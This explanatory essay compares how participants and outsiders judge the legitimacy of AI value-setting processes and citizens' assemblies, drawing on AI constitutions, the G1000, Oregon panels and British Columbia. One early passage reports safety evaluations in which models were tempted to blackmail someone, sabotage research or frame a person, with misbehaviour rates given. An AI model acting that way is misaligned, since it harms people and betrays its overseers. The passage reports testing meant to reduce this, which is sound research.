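# Why participants and outsiders judge the legitimacy of AI value-setting processes differently

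## What is an AI value-setting process, and what makes one legitimate?

An AI value-setting process is any procedure for deciding which values or rules developers will train an AI system to follow. Chatbots need such rules because people disagree about how they should answer some requests, such as those for an argument for one side of a political dispute, sexual content, or a frank opinion on a conspiracy theory. Company staff make most of these decisions. Since 2023 several developers have also asked members of the public, partly in the hope that more people will accept the result as fair.

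Citizens' assemblies are the best-studied processes similar to these exercises. In an assembly, ordinary people meet over several days or weekends, usually at a government's request, to learn about an issue and recommend what to do. Participants usually rate the experience highly, but many outsiders say in surveys that they are unsure about assemblies or distrust them. If AI developers' exercises follow the same pattern, a company could win the approval of a thousand participants and convince almost nobody else.

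### How a written document shapes a model

Some large developers write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec. In a talk at Yale Law School, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write Claude's constitution, defined such a document as "a description of the intended values and behavior for an AI system".

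It is tempting to picture the model looking up the document before each answer. Developers can use a constitution that way, but its more important use, according to Carlsmith, is in creating and grading the material on which they train the model. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, described how this works at Anthropic. The starting point is a model that has learned to predict text from a huge stock of human writing. Training on the constitution then has three parts:

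1. Developers train the model on computer-written documents about the constitution, along with stories in which an AI behaves as the constitution recommends. This teaches the model what the document contains.
2. They train it on example conversations in which the assistant's answers fit the constitution.
3. They use reinforcement learning: the model produces answers, a scoring system rewards some more than others, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Anthropic has Claude itself use the constitution to rank possible responses.

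The second part shows most clearly how the constitution is used. For one set of examples, the researchers split the constitution into sections and generated situations in which a user wants advice on a difficult problem. Claude drafted a reply, then rewrote it with the relevant section provided. The researchers tested the resulting models on scenarios that tempt an AI to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model misbehaved in 19% of cases without the rewriting step, compared with about 1% with it.

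Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, isolated the effect of a specification's content by training two copies of a small open model. They wrote two specifications that favoured the same cheeses, for instance cream cheese over Brie, but one justified the preference by affordability and the other by attachment to American culture. They trained each copy on documents about one of the specifications, then trained both on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability specification went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The other took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. This is a toy case, but identical examples of behaviour led to different values, which is a reason to care who writes the justifications in a specification as well as who writes the rules.

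A document only sets a target for a model's behavior. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models do not fully match the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a new version or accidentally teach the wrong thing, and it never covers every situation that users create. A model can also give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong behavior later. So a member of the public who approves a rule is approving what the company intends, and whether the model follows the rule is a separate technical question.

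### Why developers ask the public

According to Carlsmith, a very small number of people write these documents, with input from others across their organisations. Anthropic also sought comments from outside experts on the constitution it published in January 2026. OpenAI's process includes more people, all of them employees. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final version.

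However capable models become, somebody will still have to decide which trade-offs between values they should make. Discussing the instruction to be "helpful and safe", OpenAI says that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but cannot settle these trade-offs. The case for including the public is partly about who decides. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) cites research finding that the values language models express tend to reflect a limited slice of society, and notes that the people a system harms are often well placed to recognise the harm.

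Huang and colleagues take their main argument for a public procedure from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. He argues that the task is to find principles that people widely regard as fair, which doesn't require first establishing the true moral theory. People who disagree about the principles may still accept them if the procedure gave no one an arbitrary advantage. Huang and colleagues present their method as one attempt at such a procedure, because every participant has an equal chance to express views and to vote. But people who were never invited had no vote, so equality among participants is not enough to make the argument apply to them.

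Developers also have self-interested reasons to use democratic processes. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) argues that for several important kinds of decision, such a process would cost a company much less than reacting to new regulation, a forced break-up or a loss of public trust. It adds that the process can help a company act when its staff or outside critics want different things. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a report on one such exercise, names greater legitimacy as a key goal.

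### Where the public can enter

Members of the public can propose rules and vote on one another's proposals, as Americans did in Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. They can rank sample answers, as about 1,000 people in 19 countries did for OpenAI's collective alignment survey. They can also deliberate, discussing a question with each other before giving a view, as in Meta's Community Forums.

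These tasks leave different amounts of work for the company. Someone who votes for "the AI should not say racist things" has endorsed something close to a finished rule, while ranking four answers to a question about politics only shows a preference, and a researcher or a computer must guess the rule behind it. OpenAI asked participants to rank answers and explain their rankings, then used staff and AI models to turn the results into proposed changes. According to OpenAI's alignment blog, participants also scored possible features of an answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. But the company did not ask them afterward whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

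The form of the documents also affects how the public can vote on them. Anthropic used to train Claude on a list of separate principles, and it now uses a long text that explains its reasoning and leaves much to the model's judgment. People can vote on a list line by line, but it is much less clear how a thousand of them would vote on a connected argument.

Someone must decide how much force the input has, whatever form it takes. Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale for this from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0 the company decides alone. At Level 1 a public process informs the company, which interprets the results as it likes. At Level 2 the process produces finished rules that take effect by default, although the company can amend or veto them through a procedure set in advance. From Level 3 upwards the results bind the company, within the limits of law and technical feasibility, and the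 top two levels also cover who starts a process and who designs it. OpenAI's survey belongs at Level 1 because the company reviewed the proposals internally, then adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside.

### Mini-publics and how organisers fill them

A mini-public is a small group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a recommendation. Citizens' assemblies are the kind with more members and longer discussions. A deliberative poll is another kind, in which members answer the same survey before and after their discussion, often alongside a control group that does not join the discussion.

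Recruitment normally takes two draws, with a round of volunteering in between. In 2017 the parliament of the Brussels region wanted 40 residents for a panel on transport. Its president sent an official letter to 8,000 people picked at random, and 377 of them, a little under 5%, said they were willing to come. The organisers then drew the 40 members from these volunteers by stratified sampling, which means they balanced the draw so that the panel would resemble the region in sex, age, education, occupation, household, nationality, municipality and usual means of transport. This left more than 300 volunteers without a place.

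The first draw gives everyone on the list the same chance of receiving an invitation. The second is meant to correct for differences in who volunteers, since older and better-educated people accept such invitations more often. It can correct only for characteristics the organisers measure. A panel may have the correct share of young people without degrees and still consist entirely of people who like the idea of discussing public policy for several days. Researchers call this self-selection, meaning that people who accept an invitation differ from those who decline it, sometimes in ways that no quota captures.

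AI developers have often recruited participants differently. Huang and colleagues used a survey company to recruit a sample that matched the American adult population on age, gender, income and region, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Their participants read short statements on a website and voted on them without meeting one another. OpenAI required its participants to read English. Neither exercise was a mini-public in the sense above.

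### Two meanings of "legitimate"

When researchers report that a process has high legitimacy, they usually mean perceived legitimacy, the extent to which people believe the process is fair and its decisions deserve acceptance. Surveys can measure this. Normative legitimacy is whether the process has the right to decide, whatever people believe. A survey alone can't establish this, because it depends on an argument about what gives anyone the right to make rules for others.

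Suppose a developer invites 500 people to spend a weekend discussing how its chatbot should treat political topics. The discussion is friendly and well run, and nine in ten participants call the process fair. The participants don't know that the company settled the rules a month earlier and will ignore whatever they recommend. Perceived legitimacy is high, but the weekend does not give the company a right to impose those rules.

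The normative legitimacy of AI constitutions is in doubt even without survey evidence. According to a 2026 article in Lawfare, an outlet on law and security, they differ from legal constitutions because no democratic process has signalled the consent of the people they affect, and no independent body rules on disputes over their meaning. Carlsmith, speaking for himself, said that elected governments are a much better source of democratic will than a focus group, and that even full involvement by American democracy would leave out most of the people whose lives are at stake. Philosophers similarly disagree about whether mini-publics can speak for people outside them.

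Researchers also divide legitimacy by its source, and surveys have questions for each part:

| Source | What it depends on | A typical survey question |
|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | Who takes part | Did the participants reflect the diversity of the population? |
| Process legitimacy | How the group reaches its decision | Did participants listen to one another, or only push their own opinions? |
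| Output legitimacy | What results from the decision | Do you support the recommendations? |

Some studies call the "process" row of this table "throughput". A procedure can do well on one row and badly on another. For example, a representative panel may deliberate badly, and a sensible discussion may produce recommendations that nobody acts on. The limitations that OpenAI listed for its own survey involve more than one row. The English requirement skewed who could take part, which affects input. The company also worried that a procedure with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy", because people find such parts harder to interpret. This is a process problem, and a participant who saw only the ranking screen would find it hard to notice.

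### Who is doing the judging

A participant is someone who took part in the process under judgment. Everyone else is an outsider. Unselected volunteers, like the 300 or so people in Brussels who said yes but were not chosen in the second draw, are the outsiders closest to the process. Others never volunteered but know that the process took place, perhaps from the news. The rest have never heard of it, and for most mini-publics they are the great majority.

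What a gap in ratings means depends on which of these groups researchers compare. Participants and unselected volunteers both accepted the invitation, so a gap between their ratings is more likely to come from the experience of taking part. The comparison is imperfect because the second draw favours people from groups with few volunteers, and those not selected tend to be older and better educated than the panel. A gap between participants and the general public is harder to interpret because it combines the effect of taking part with self-selection and differences in knowledge.

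Outsiders who have never heard of a process can rate it only after a researcher describes it, so their answers will depend partly on that description. Their answers may also reflect what they already think of the organisation in charge. Ovadya and colleagues therefore treat public awareness of a process and public belief in its legitimacy as separate conditions for the acceptance of its decisions. The public could know about an AI company's process without believing it is legitimate.

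How to respond to the gap between participants' and outsiders' judgments of the same process depends on its cause. If outsiders are doubtful mainly because they know little about the process, better information might bring them closer to the participants' view. If participants approve mainly because they are the kind of people who accept such invitations, their approval is weak evidence of what anyone else would think after the same experience. Even a full explanation of the gap would leave open whether an AI system's values are justified, because the rules in a constitution or model specification apply to everyone who uses the model, and nearly all of those people are outsiders.

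## How do participants and outsiders rate citizens' assemblies?

Participants and members of the public usually answer different survey questions about citizens' assemblies. Organisers ask participants at the end of an event how it went. Pollsters ask members of the public, most of whom know nothing about any particular assembly, whether they would trust one or whether the idea is a good one. Participants appear enthusiastic in these surveys and the public appears doubtful, partly because their views do differ and partly because they were asked different questions.

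### Participants at the G1000

On 11 November 2011, 704 people met in Brussels for the G1000, a one-day citizens' summit. Belgium's parties had been negotiating over a new government for more than 500 days, and the volunteers who organised the summit wanted to close the gap they saw between politicians and citizens. They paid for it entirely with private donations. Participants sat at 81 tables, each with a trained facilitator, to discuss social security, the distribution of wealth during the financial crisis, and immigration. After each round of discussion, they voted on proposals from the tables.

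Participants rated the G1000 highly afterwards. *The G1000* (Caluwaerts and Reuchamps, 2012) reports that well over 90% of them said others had shown sincere interest in what they were saying, and 75% felt they had been treated with much respect. More than 75% thought the G1000 had made good decisions. The questionnaire did not define "decisions", so respondents could have been thinking of the talk at their own table, the proposals, the votes or the whole day. About half said the invited experts had no influence on their opinions, while 23% said the experts had changed their minds.

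Caluwaerts and Reuchamps coordinated the methodology of the event they evaluated, and they do not say how many people responded. Still, the result is in line with earlier studies. Már and Gastil (2021), in *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, summarize those studies by writing that such events "earn high marks for procedural quality".

Some participants were unhappy with the process. Before each vote, a central desk of six people sorted the ideas from all the tables into clusters, and an idea that had come up only once or twice could be lost. Caluwaerts and Reuchamps acknowledge in *Strengthening democracy through bottom-up deliberation* (2014) that some of the people whose ideas were lost said in the questionnaire that nobody had taken their opinions seriously, but they don't say how many. Participants also indicated that the organisers had expected a great deal of them in very little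 time, which is plausible because the day covered three of the hardest topics in Belgian politics.

Participants also answered the questionnaire too early to judge what would become of their work. When Caluwaerts and Reuchamps later searched the records of parliamentary debates, they found 12 references to the G1000, only two of which mentioned one of its proposals. They graded the event "very negative" on the political weight of its results.

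### The people missing from the ratings

The G1000's recruiters dialled random telephone numbers, and only around 3% of the people they invited said yes. About 30% of those who had confirmed then failed to turn up. The high ratings therefore come from the roughly 2% of people invited by telephone who took part.

Caluwaerts and Reuchamps offer several explanations for the dropout rate. The day was a sunny public holiday, there was a train strike in the morning, and the organisers paid for participants' train tickets but not for their time. The rate was also similar to that of other mini-publics. It is less clear who dropped out. Earlier research had suggested that women would be more likely to do so, but women made up 52% of those who came. The organisers expected to lose more people who were uneasy with politics or had little interest in it, and refusals were more common in minority groups.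 The organisers therefore reserved a tenth of the places for people reached through grassroots organisations, including some that work with homeless people and people of foreign origin.

These dropouts left before the event began, so they weren't judging how it went, but their absence limits what the ratings can support. The ratings come from people who were willing to give up a holiday to discuss social security with strangers, and people who would have hated the day were unlikely to attend.

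### Trust among voters in three American states

Már and Gastil provide the most detailed evidence on outsiders. They studied panels based on the Citizens' Initiative Review, a kind of mini-public that began in Oregon. About 20 voters meet for several days, hear from supporters and opponents of a ballot proposal, question experts, and write a one-page statement to help other voters decide. In 2018 organisers ran such panels in Oregon, Massachusetts and California. In the last weeks before that November's elections, Már and Gastil surveyed 1,561 people online: 203 in the Portland area of Oregon, 613 in Massachusetts and 745 in California.

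Már and Gastil first described mini-publics to respondents as "assemblies made up of randomly selected citizens that study issues carefully" and then make recommendations or decisions. They then asked respondents eight questions, each about how much they would trust a hypothetical mini-public that had a particular job. One, for example, could force public officials to vote on specific laws. Már and Gastil combined the answers into a trust score from 0 to 1, and the mean was 0.49.

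Between 33% and 42% of respondents, depending on the question, were "unsure" whether they would trust a mini-public. When asked about making decisions on behalf of the wider public, 25% said they would trust one, 39% said they would not, and 36% were unsure.

Már and Gastil write in their abstract that respondents are uncertain or lean towards distrust, but in their conclusion that the results show "broad—but modest—public legitimacy". A mean of 0.49 is compatible with either description, but it rules out the idea that most American voters have a settled view, for or against.

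The score is also a rating of mini-publics in general. Some of the eight questions described a mini-public with powers that no Citizens' Initiative Review panel has had, since those panels only write a page of advice. A respondent could reasonably distrust a randomly chosen group with the power to decide for everyone and still be content with the panel in their own state.

In the survey, people of colour trusted mini-publics slightly more than white respondents did, and people on low incomes slightly more than the affluent. The results mostly contradicted Már and Gastil's expectation that people from less powerful groups would be more suspicious because richer and better-connected members might dominate the discussion. Older people trusted mini-publics a little less than the young. Party affiliation made the largest difference, with Republicans less trusting than Democrats, but none of these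 characteristics strongly predicted trust.

### A better description did not raise trust

If people are unsure because they know little about mini-publics, an obvious remedy is to tell them more. Már and Gastil tried this with a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly give respondents different descriptions so that they can measure the effect of each. The 554 Californians who took part all read the statement by their state's panel, which had studied a proposal on rent control. They also read a description of the panel, twice, and its wording varied in four respects:

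- Some respondents read that the members were "randomly selected", others only that they were "chosen".
- Some read that the panel met for four consecutive days and used a well-tested discussion procedure.
- Some read that advocates and opponents of the proposal took part.
- Some read that the members had access to independent policy experts.

None of these four features raised respondents' trust in mini-publics, although organisers advertise all of them as reasons to trust the result. Mentioning random selection, the length of the discussion or the experts made no detectable difference, and mentioning advocates and opponents lowered trust by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

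That last finding is fragile because it is one significant result among four tests, and it would miss the stricter threshold that statisticians often apply to four tests at once. The drop looked larger among Republicans (0.07) than among Democrats (0.03), but that difference could easily be chance. Már and Gastil want to see the finding repeated before anyone relies on it, and they point out that California has about twice as many registered Democrats as Republicans.

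The finding that none of the four features increased trust is more secure. Given the margins of error, each could have raised trust by at most about 0.04, which would hardly move anyone from doubtful to convinced. But the trust questions included a definition of a mini-public that mentioned random selection and careful study, so respondents whose description left these out still read about them before answering. The experiment also varied what people read about one panel but measured their trust in mini-publics of all kinds, including powerful ones. A single sentence about a rent control panel might improve someone's opinion of that panel without changing their view of mini-publics in general. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that a well-worded paragraph will win people over, but it didn't test the effect of months of news coverage or a friend's account of taking part.

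### Voters used the panels' statements whether or not they trusted them

Már and Gastil also measured what the statements did to voters. In each state some respondents read only the official voter pamphlet. Others read the panel's statement, either as well as the pamphlet or, in California, in place of it. (Oregon had a third group, which read the statement alone.)

In Oregon the proposal was a bond to pay for affordable housing. Among respondents who saw only the pamphlet, 54% favoured it and 27% opposed it. Among those who also saw the statement, 36% favoured it and 49% opposed it. The panel's members had opposed the measure by 12 to 8, and although respondents never saw this tally, their votes moved in the same direction. Each group had only about 70 people, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain.

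Californians also moved towards their panel, whose members favoured rent control by 12 to 8. Support for the proposal was 28% among those who had only the pamphlet and 33% among those who read the statement, while opposition was 40% and 34% respectively. This change fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

In Massachusetts, where the proposal concerned hospital staffing, the statement had no detectable effect on voting intentions, but it did improve respondents' knowledge. Respondents rated factual claims about the proposal as true or false and said how sure they were. People who had seen only the pamphlet tended to be wrong, while those who had also read the statement tended to be right. Már and Gastil found no such gain in knowledge in the other two states.

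They had predicted that people who trusted mini-publics would learn more from the statements and follow them more closely, but in all three states they found no significant difference between people with high and low trust. In Massachusetts the gain in knowledge was, if anything, larger among the less trusting. The Oregon sample was big enough to detect only a large difference, but the California and Massachusetts samples were several times bigger.

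Outsiders who say they don't trust mini-publics may still read what one has written and change their minds because of it. Már and Gastil asked people to consider a page of information and then decide for themselves, which demands much less than accepting somebody else's decision. Low trust was not much of an obstacle to doing that.

### Fifteen European countries

*Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition* (Pilet, Bol and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger survey, of more than 15,000 adults in 15 Western European countries, conducted in March and early April 2020. ("Sortition" is selection by lot.) Respondents were told in two sentences that people sometimes talk about letting a group of citizens, selected by lot, meet for several days and make policy decisions as a parliament does. They then rated the bigger request, letting such a group "make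 decisions instead of politicians", from 0 (a very bad idea) to 10 (a very good idea).

Support for citizens' assemblies averaged 4.32 on a scale from 0 to 10, a little below the midpoint. Answers varied widely, with about 18% of respondents choosing 0, 14% choosing the midpoint and only about 6% choosing 10. Support was somewhat lower in Denmark and Norway and somewhat higher in French-speaking Belgium, but the differences between countries were fairly small.

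Nearly all real assemblies only advise, but Pilet and colleagues chose the radical wording because they worried that people with no great liking for assemblies would approve of an advisory one as harmless. They warn readers to keep this choice in mind and cite earlier studies in which advisory assemblies attracted more support. Their figure of 4.32 is best understood as a rating of a proposal to replace politicians in some decisions, and it is higher than one might have guessed for such a proposal.

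How uncertain people appear also depends on the format of the question. Only 5% of the Europeans in this survey answered "don't know", while a third or more of American respondents were "unsure". The Europeans probably had not thought that much harder about the matter. Someone with no opinion can pick a number near the middle of an eleven-point scale, and the researchers will count it as a moderate view.

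In this survey, people with less education, less confidence in their own grasp of politics and a lower opinion of political elites were more supportive of giving panels power. Yet educated people are more likely to accept a place on a panel, which makes it hard to explain outsiders' views simply by assuming that outsiders resemble the people who decline invitations. People interested in politics were slightly more supportive, but highly interested people were also more likely to be firmly opposed.

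King's College London's announcement of the results, *Study finds Europeans are not ready for citizens assemblies*, suggests that the public is not familiar enough with the benefits of assemblies. That may be true, but the survey gives it little support. Pilet and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between how many assemblies a country had held since 1990 and how favourable its people were towards them. As they point out, this could mean that familiarity makes no difference, or that assemblies get so little publicity that even people in countries with many of them are unfamiliar with them.

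### Most people know very little about real assemblies

Even a national citizens' assembly can get little publicity. Scotland's first began in 2019 with a very broad question, what kind of country the Scots were seeking to build, and made its recommendations in early 2021. According to the Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland*, a research report by government researchers and independent academics, 65% of the public answered "don't know" in October 2019 when asked to describe what the assembly did. In March 2021, after it had finished, just under 50% still gave that answer. At that point, 78% said they had not engaged with it in any way, even by reading an article or hearing about it on the radio. About 4% felt they knew a lot about it, compared with 25% for the Scottish Parliament.

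The problem was where news about the assembly appeared, rather than hostile journalism. Of the 206 news items the researchers collected, the *Sun*, *Mail*, *Mirror* and *Express*, which have by far the most readers, published 14 between them, while the *Herald*, a broadsheet with about 1% of the newspaper market, published 38. The researchers classed only 12% of the 206 items as generally negative.

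Even these low awareness figures may be too high, because two per cent of respondents said they had volunteered for Scotland's later climate assembly, which did not accept volunteers.

People can answer survey questions about an assembly they have barely heard of. In March 2021, 40% of respondents agreed that the assembly had answered its main question. At least 35% said they didn't know, so at most a quarter disagreed, fewer than had no view.

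A majority of the same respondents backed each of the assembly's recommendations, from 56% for giving each citizen a central bank account at birth to 82% for a living wage. The recommendation to hold more mini-publics had 63% support, with 17% against and 20% unsure. Results were similar in Belgium, where Caluwaerts and Reuchamps asked a random sample of the population about six of the G1000's proposals. Large majorities supported all of them except a universal basic income.

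These majorities do not show that people trust the assemblies, because someone who favours a living wage will say so whoever proposes it. The Scottish researchers say that many of the answers were probably first impressions, which different wording could have changed. They also could not tell whether people liked the recommendations because they trusted the assembly, or trusted the assembly because they liked the recommendations. Another of their figures shows how lightly people answer such questions. After the assembly had ended, 70% of the public said they would have been likely to accept an invitation to take part, but when recruiters for the G1000 telephoned people, 3% accepted.

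Oregon's panels have reached more of their public, probably because the state prints their statements in a pamphlet that it sends to every registered household. *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?* (Warren and Gastil, 2015) reports telephone surveys showing that awareness of the panels rose from 40% of voters in 2010 to 54% in 2014. Most of those surveyed in 2014 had learned about the panels from the pamphlet, and only a quarter had heard of them through the mass media. Two-thirds of the voters who knew about the panels that year read their statements. This is about as high as public awareness of a mini-public gets, yet almost half of Oregon's voters still didn't know about the panels after four years.

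This low awareness probably helps explain why researchers struggle to find effects on the wider public. *Innovations in Democratic Governance* (Michels, 2011) compared several forms of citizen participation in Western countries and concluded that only participants could perceive the benefits. The evidence has grown slowly since then. *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* (Van der Does and Jacquet, 2021) reviewed 60 studies of spillover, meaning effects that last after participants go home or that reach people who never took part. It judged the evidence for most of these effects tentative because so few studies had tested any one of them.

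### What British Columbia's voters made of their assembly

The Canadian province of British Columbia came closest to fully testing an assembly's standing with the public. In 2004 its government convened a citizens' assembly, made up mainly of one man and one woman from each electoral district, and gave it ten months to decide whether the province should change its voting system. The members voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates in districts that elect several representatives. The government had promised to put any recommendation for change to a referendum, and in May 2005 the proposal won 57.7% of the vote, short of the 60% it needed to pass.

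*Deliberation, information, and trust* (Cutler, Johnston and colleagues, 2009) examined how voters had reached their decision. Most knew very little about the proposed system, according to Warren and Gastil's summary of the survey results. Many seem to have considered who was proposing it instead of rejecting something they did not understand. About three-fifths of voters were what Cutler and colleagues called "distrustful populists". They wanted to know whether the assembly's members were ordinary people like themselves with the public interest in view, and those who believed so were more likely to vote yes. A second, better-educated group cared about this and about the members' competence. In both groups, people who knew more about the assembly tended to think better of it.

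A witness who described this research to the Canadian parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, also said that voters who understood the proposed system well tended to support it on its merits. The citizens' assembly's role in proposing it mattered more to voters who had not studied it.

The province voted on the same system again in 2009, and only 39% said yes. Warren and Gastil take this as support for their view that the assembly had made the proposal credible, because by then the public had forgotten the assembly. This is plausible, but support could also have fallen for other reasons in the four years between the votes.

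British Columbians who knew more about their assembly trusted it more, but in the Californian experiment, people who read more about their panel did not. One explanation is that British Columbians chose how much to learn, and those who already liked the idea of electoral reform had more reason to follow the news about it, so their approval may have come before their knowledge. Már and Gastil avoided this problem by randomly assigning what people read. But a sentence in an online survey is a poor substitute for a ten-month process that included public hearings, and it gave respondents no chance to find out whether the members were people like them.

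Researchers also disagree about whether to count British Columbia as a success. Már and Gastil cite the Canadian assemblies on electoral reform as evidence that an assembly "can fail for want of a public willing to follow its guidance". Gastil's earlier paper with Warren was more positive, and its reading seems fairer for British Columbia in 2005. A clear majority of voters followed the assembly's guidance on a technical subject that few of them understood. The proposal failed because the government required 60% of the vote.

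### Mini-publics compared with the alternatives

A trust score of 0.49 looks better when compared with how the public rates other institutions. In 2014, researchers asked more than 1,000 Oregon voters online about the quality of the judgments that different public bodies make. Warren and Gastil report that 48% rated the state's citizen panels as good or very good, the same share as for criminal juries, compared with 36% for the state legislature and 19% for the US Congress. Only 13% rated the panels poor or very poor. Voters who were "very aware" of the panels rated them higher than those who were "somewhat aware", although here too, people who liked the panels may have paid more attention to them.

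Jacobs and Kaufmann (2021) made the comparison more directly, in a survey experiment in the United States. Respondents judged a public decision more legitimate if it involved a mini-public than if citizens had played no part, but no more legitimate than if it involved self-selected citizens. The second finding is awkward for most theorists of mini-publics, who regard random selection as the main source of a mini-public's authority. Other experiments on the composition of mini-publics have had mixed results. One in Northern Ireland reached a similar finding, but one in Finland found that people did prefer random selection.

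Taken with the Oregon figures, this suggests that few outsiders are enthusiastic about mini-publics, but many would still rather have one than leave the decision to officials alone. They seem to value the public having some part in the decision, and may give organisers little extra credit for choosing participants by lottery.

### How large is the difference?

A direct comparison would require asking participants and the public the same questions about the same process. Caluwaerts and Reuchamps came close with the G1000, surveying its participants and a representative sample of 1,000 Belgians, but they report the two groups' answers to different questions. Participants rated the respect they had received and the decisions as a whole, while the public rated six individual proposals. None of the other researchers discussed above report answers from both groups to the same question about legitimacy.

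That leaves comparisons between different processes, which can only be rough:

| Who answered | What they judged | Favourable | Unfavourable | No clear view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1000 participants, 2011 | Whether the event made good decisions | Over 75% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Oregon voters, 2014 | Quality of the citizen panels' judgments | 48% | 13% | 39% |
| Scottish public, 2021 | Whether the assembly answered its main question | 40% | At most 25% | At least 35% |
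| Voters in three US states, 2018 | Whether they would trust a mini-public to decide for the public | 25% | 39% | 36% |

Participants appear to be about 27 to 50 percentage points more favourable than outsiders. The largest gap is the least reliable, because participants were asked how satisfied they were with the day they had just spent, while outsiders were asked whether they were willing to hand over power. The Oregon and Scottish questions are more comparable because they are about the work of real bodies, and they show a gap closer to 30 or 35 points.

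People without a clear view account for most of the shortfall in Oregon and Scotland. Among Oregon voters who did take a side, nearly four in five were favourable, about the same as the share of G1000 participants who praised its decisions. This comparison makes outsiders look somewhat more favourable than they were, because it leaves out undecided voters but includes any undecided participants. Still, opposition to the Oregon and Scottish bodies was limited. It was more common in the American and 15-country surveys, which asked about mini-publics that would take decisions for everyone.

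In British Columbia, about 95% of the citizens' assembly's members voted to recommend a new voting system, and 58% of the province's voters then supported it. These votes measured approval of the reform, and a voter could reject it while thinking the assembly was fair. The members, unlike most voters, had also spent ten months working on the question.

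## Does taking part change people, or do different people take part?

Participants may think better of citizens' assemblies than the public does because the experience impressed them, because they already viewed assemblies more favorably than most people did, or both. Comparing participants with the public can't separate these effects, so researchers also need to survey volunteers who weren't selected.

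### Why most people decline

Self-selection raises participants' ratings only if the people who stay away would have judged the process more harshly, and that depends on why they stay away. *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (Jacquet, 2017) draws on interviews with 34 people who had turned down an invitation to one of three Belgian events: the G1000, a weekend meeting in the municipality of Grez-Doiceau, and a climate panel that met over three weekends in the province of Luxembourg. About 3% of the people invited to each event responded positively.

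Three reasons for not taking part came up often. Some people wanted to keep their weekends for family or work, some already had plans, such as a wedding, and some expected the event to change nothing. Less often, people said they knew too little about politics, disliked speaking in front of strangers, or rejected anything connected with politicians. Interviewees could give several reasons.

So distrust is one of the reasons, and it takes two forms. The less common is a general belief that consultation is a trick. A man of 64 described the politicians' attitude as "let's pretend to listen to the public". People who thought this way made no exception for the G1000 or the Grez-Doiceau meeting, although both were independent of government. The more common form is doubt about impact. One businessman looked up the G1000 online to see how it could influence anyone, found that it had no means of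 doing so, and saw no point in it. Parliament's later neglect of the G1000's proposals suggests he was right. People with this doubt worried that the discussion would never reach anyone outside the room, though none of them insisted that a mini-public's recommendations should bind the government.

But some people who declined because they had other plans were disappointed to miss the event, and their absence probably makes little difference to the ratings. The ratings go up when people who think consultation is a trick stay away. Jacquet's interviews don't measure how many people belong to each group, because he sought a range of views instead of a representative sample. People who regard such events as manipulation may also have been less willing to be interviewed.

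Even if taking part improves volunteers' opinion of a process, it might not do the same for people who avoid public meetings. One retired man declined to take part because an audience had once mocked him for saying "something stupid" at a local meeting. He may have had nothing against the process, but he would probably have enjoyed it less than the people who came.

Quotas for age or education do little to correct differences like these. In *Representative Personalities?*, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024) report a large field experiment on invitations to an Austrian citizens' assembly. The people who accepted a standard invitation were unrepresentative in their "locus of control", which is how far people believe their own actions determine what happens to them. Earlier research reviewed in Kübler and Rochat's *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies* also links attendance to people's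 views of democracy and their willingness to hear conflicting opinions.

Organisers have some influence over who comes. Kübler and Rochat asked 2,710 voters in three Swiss communities, where any citizen may attend the local assembly and vote, how likely they would be to attend assemblies of various designs. Designs that emphasised community made people more willing to attend, especially those who were otherwise disengaged. The amount of self-selection can therefore differ between processes, so an estimate from one assembly may not apply to another.

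### The Brussels volunteers who missed out

In autumn 2017, the Brussels transport panel met four times in the regional parliament and wrote recommendations on subjects such as traffic and the sharing of public space. Its 40 members came from a pool of 377 volunteers. In mid-2018, after a parliamentary committee had backed the panel's work, Devillers, Vrydagh and colleagues surveyed the 336 volunteers who had not been selected, and 209 answered (*Invited but not Selected*, 2020).

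The volunteers were not typical residents. Of all 377, 79% had higher education, compared with 36% of the Brussels population, and 58% were over 50, compared with 38%. Of those who answered the survey, 59% considered themselves better informed about politics than most people, and 64% wanted parliaments to include citizens chosen by lot alongside elected members. *Tirés au sort, mais non retenus*, a French-language chapter by Devillers, Vrydagh and colleagues on the same survey, compares the 64% with a representative survey in which 29% of Belgians favoured an assembly chosen by lot. The questions differed, so the size of the gap is approximate, but the volunteers were clearly keener on the general idea than most Belgians.

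Most of them also felt positive about the panel itself (59%, with 6% negative) and about its results (61%). Yet 48% thought its members had pursued their own interests instead of the common good, and 42% thought the members had not listened to one another and had come only to defend their own opinions.

Most respondents knew little about what had happened: 51% said they had not followed the panel's work, and 62% had not read its final report. Their answers about whether people listened were largely guesses, perhaps based on how people usually behave when they argue about traffic. Devillers and colleagues suggest that many of the favourable answers expressed support for citizen participation in general more than a judgment of this panel. If so, respondents did not contradict themselves by approving of citizens' panels in principle while having a low opinion of how people behave in them.

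Devillers and colleagues wanted to know whether organisers could build public support by inviting more people, since an invitation might interest people in the result. Their survey gives little reason to expect this. Even among people who volunteered but were not selected, most paid no attention to the panel's work, and they found no significant link between following that work and supporting the panel's recommendations.

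### What the panel's members said

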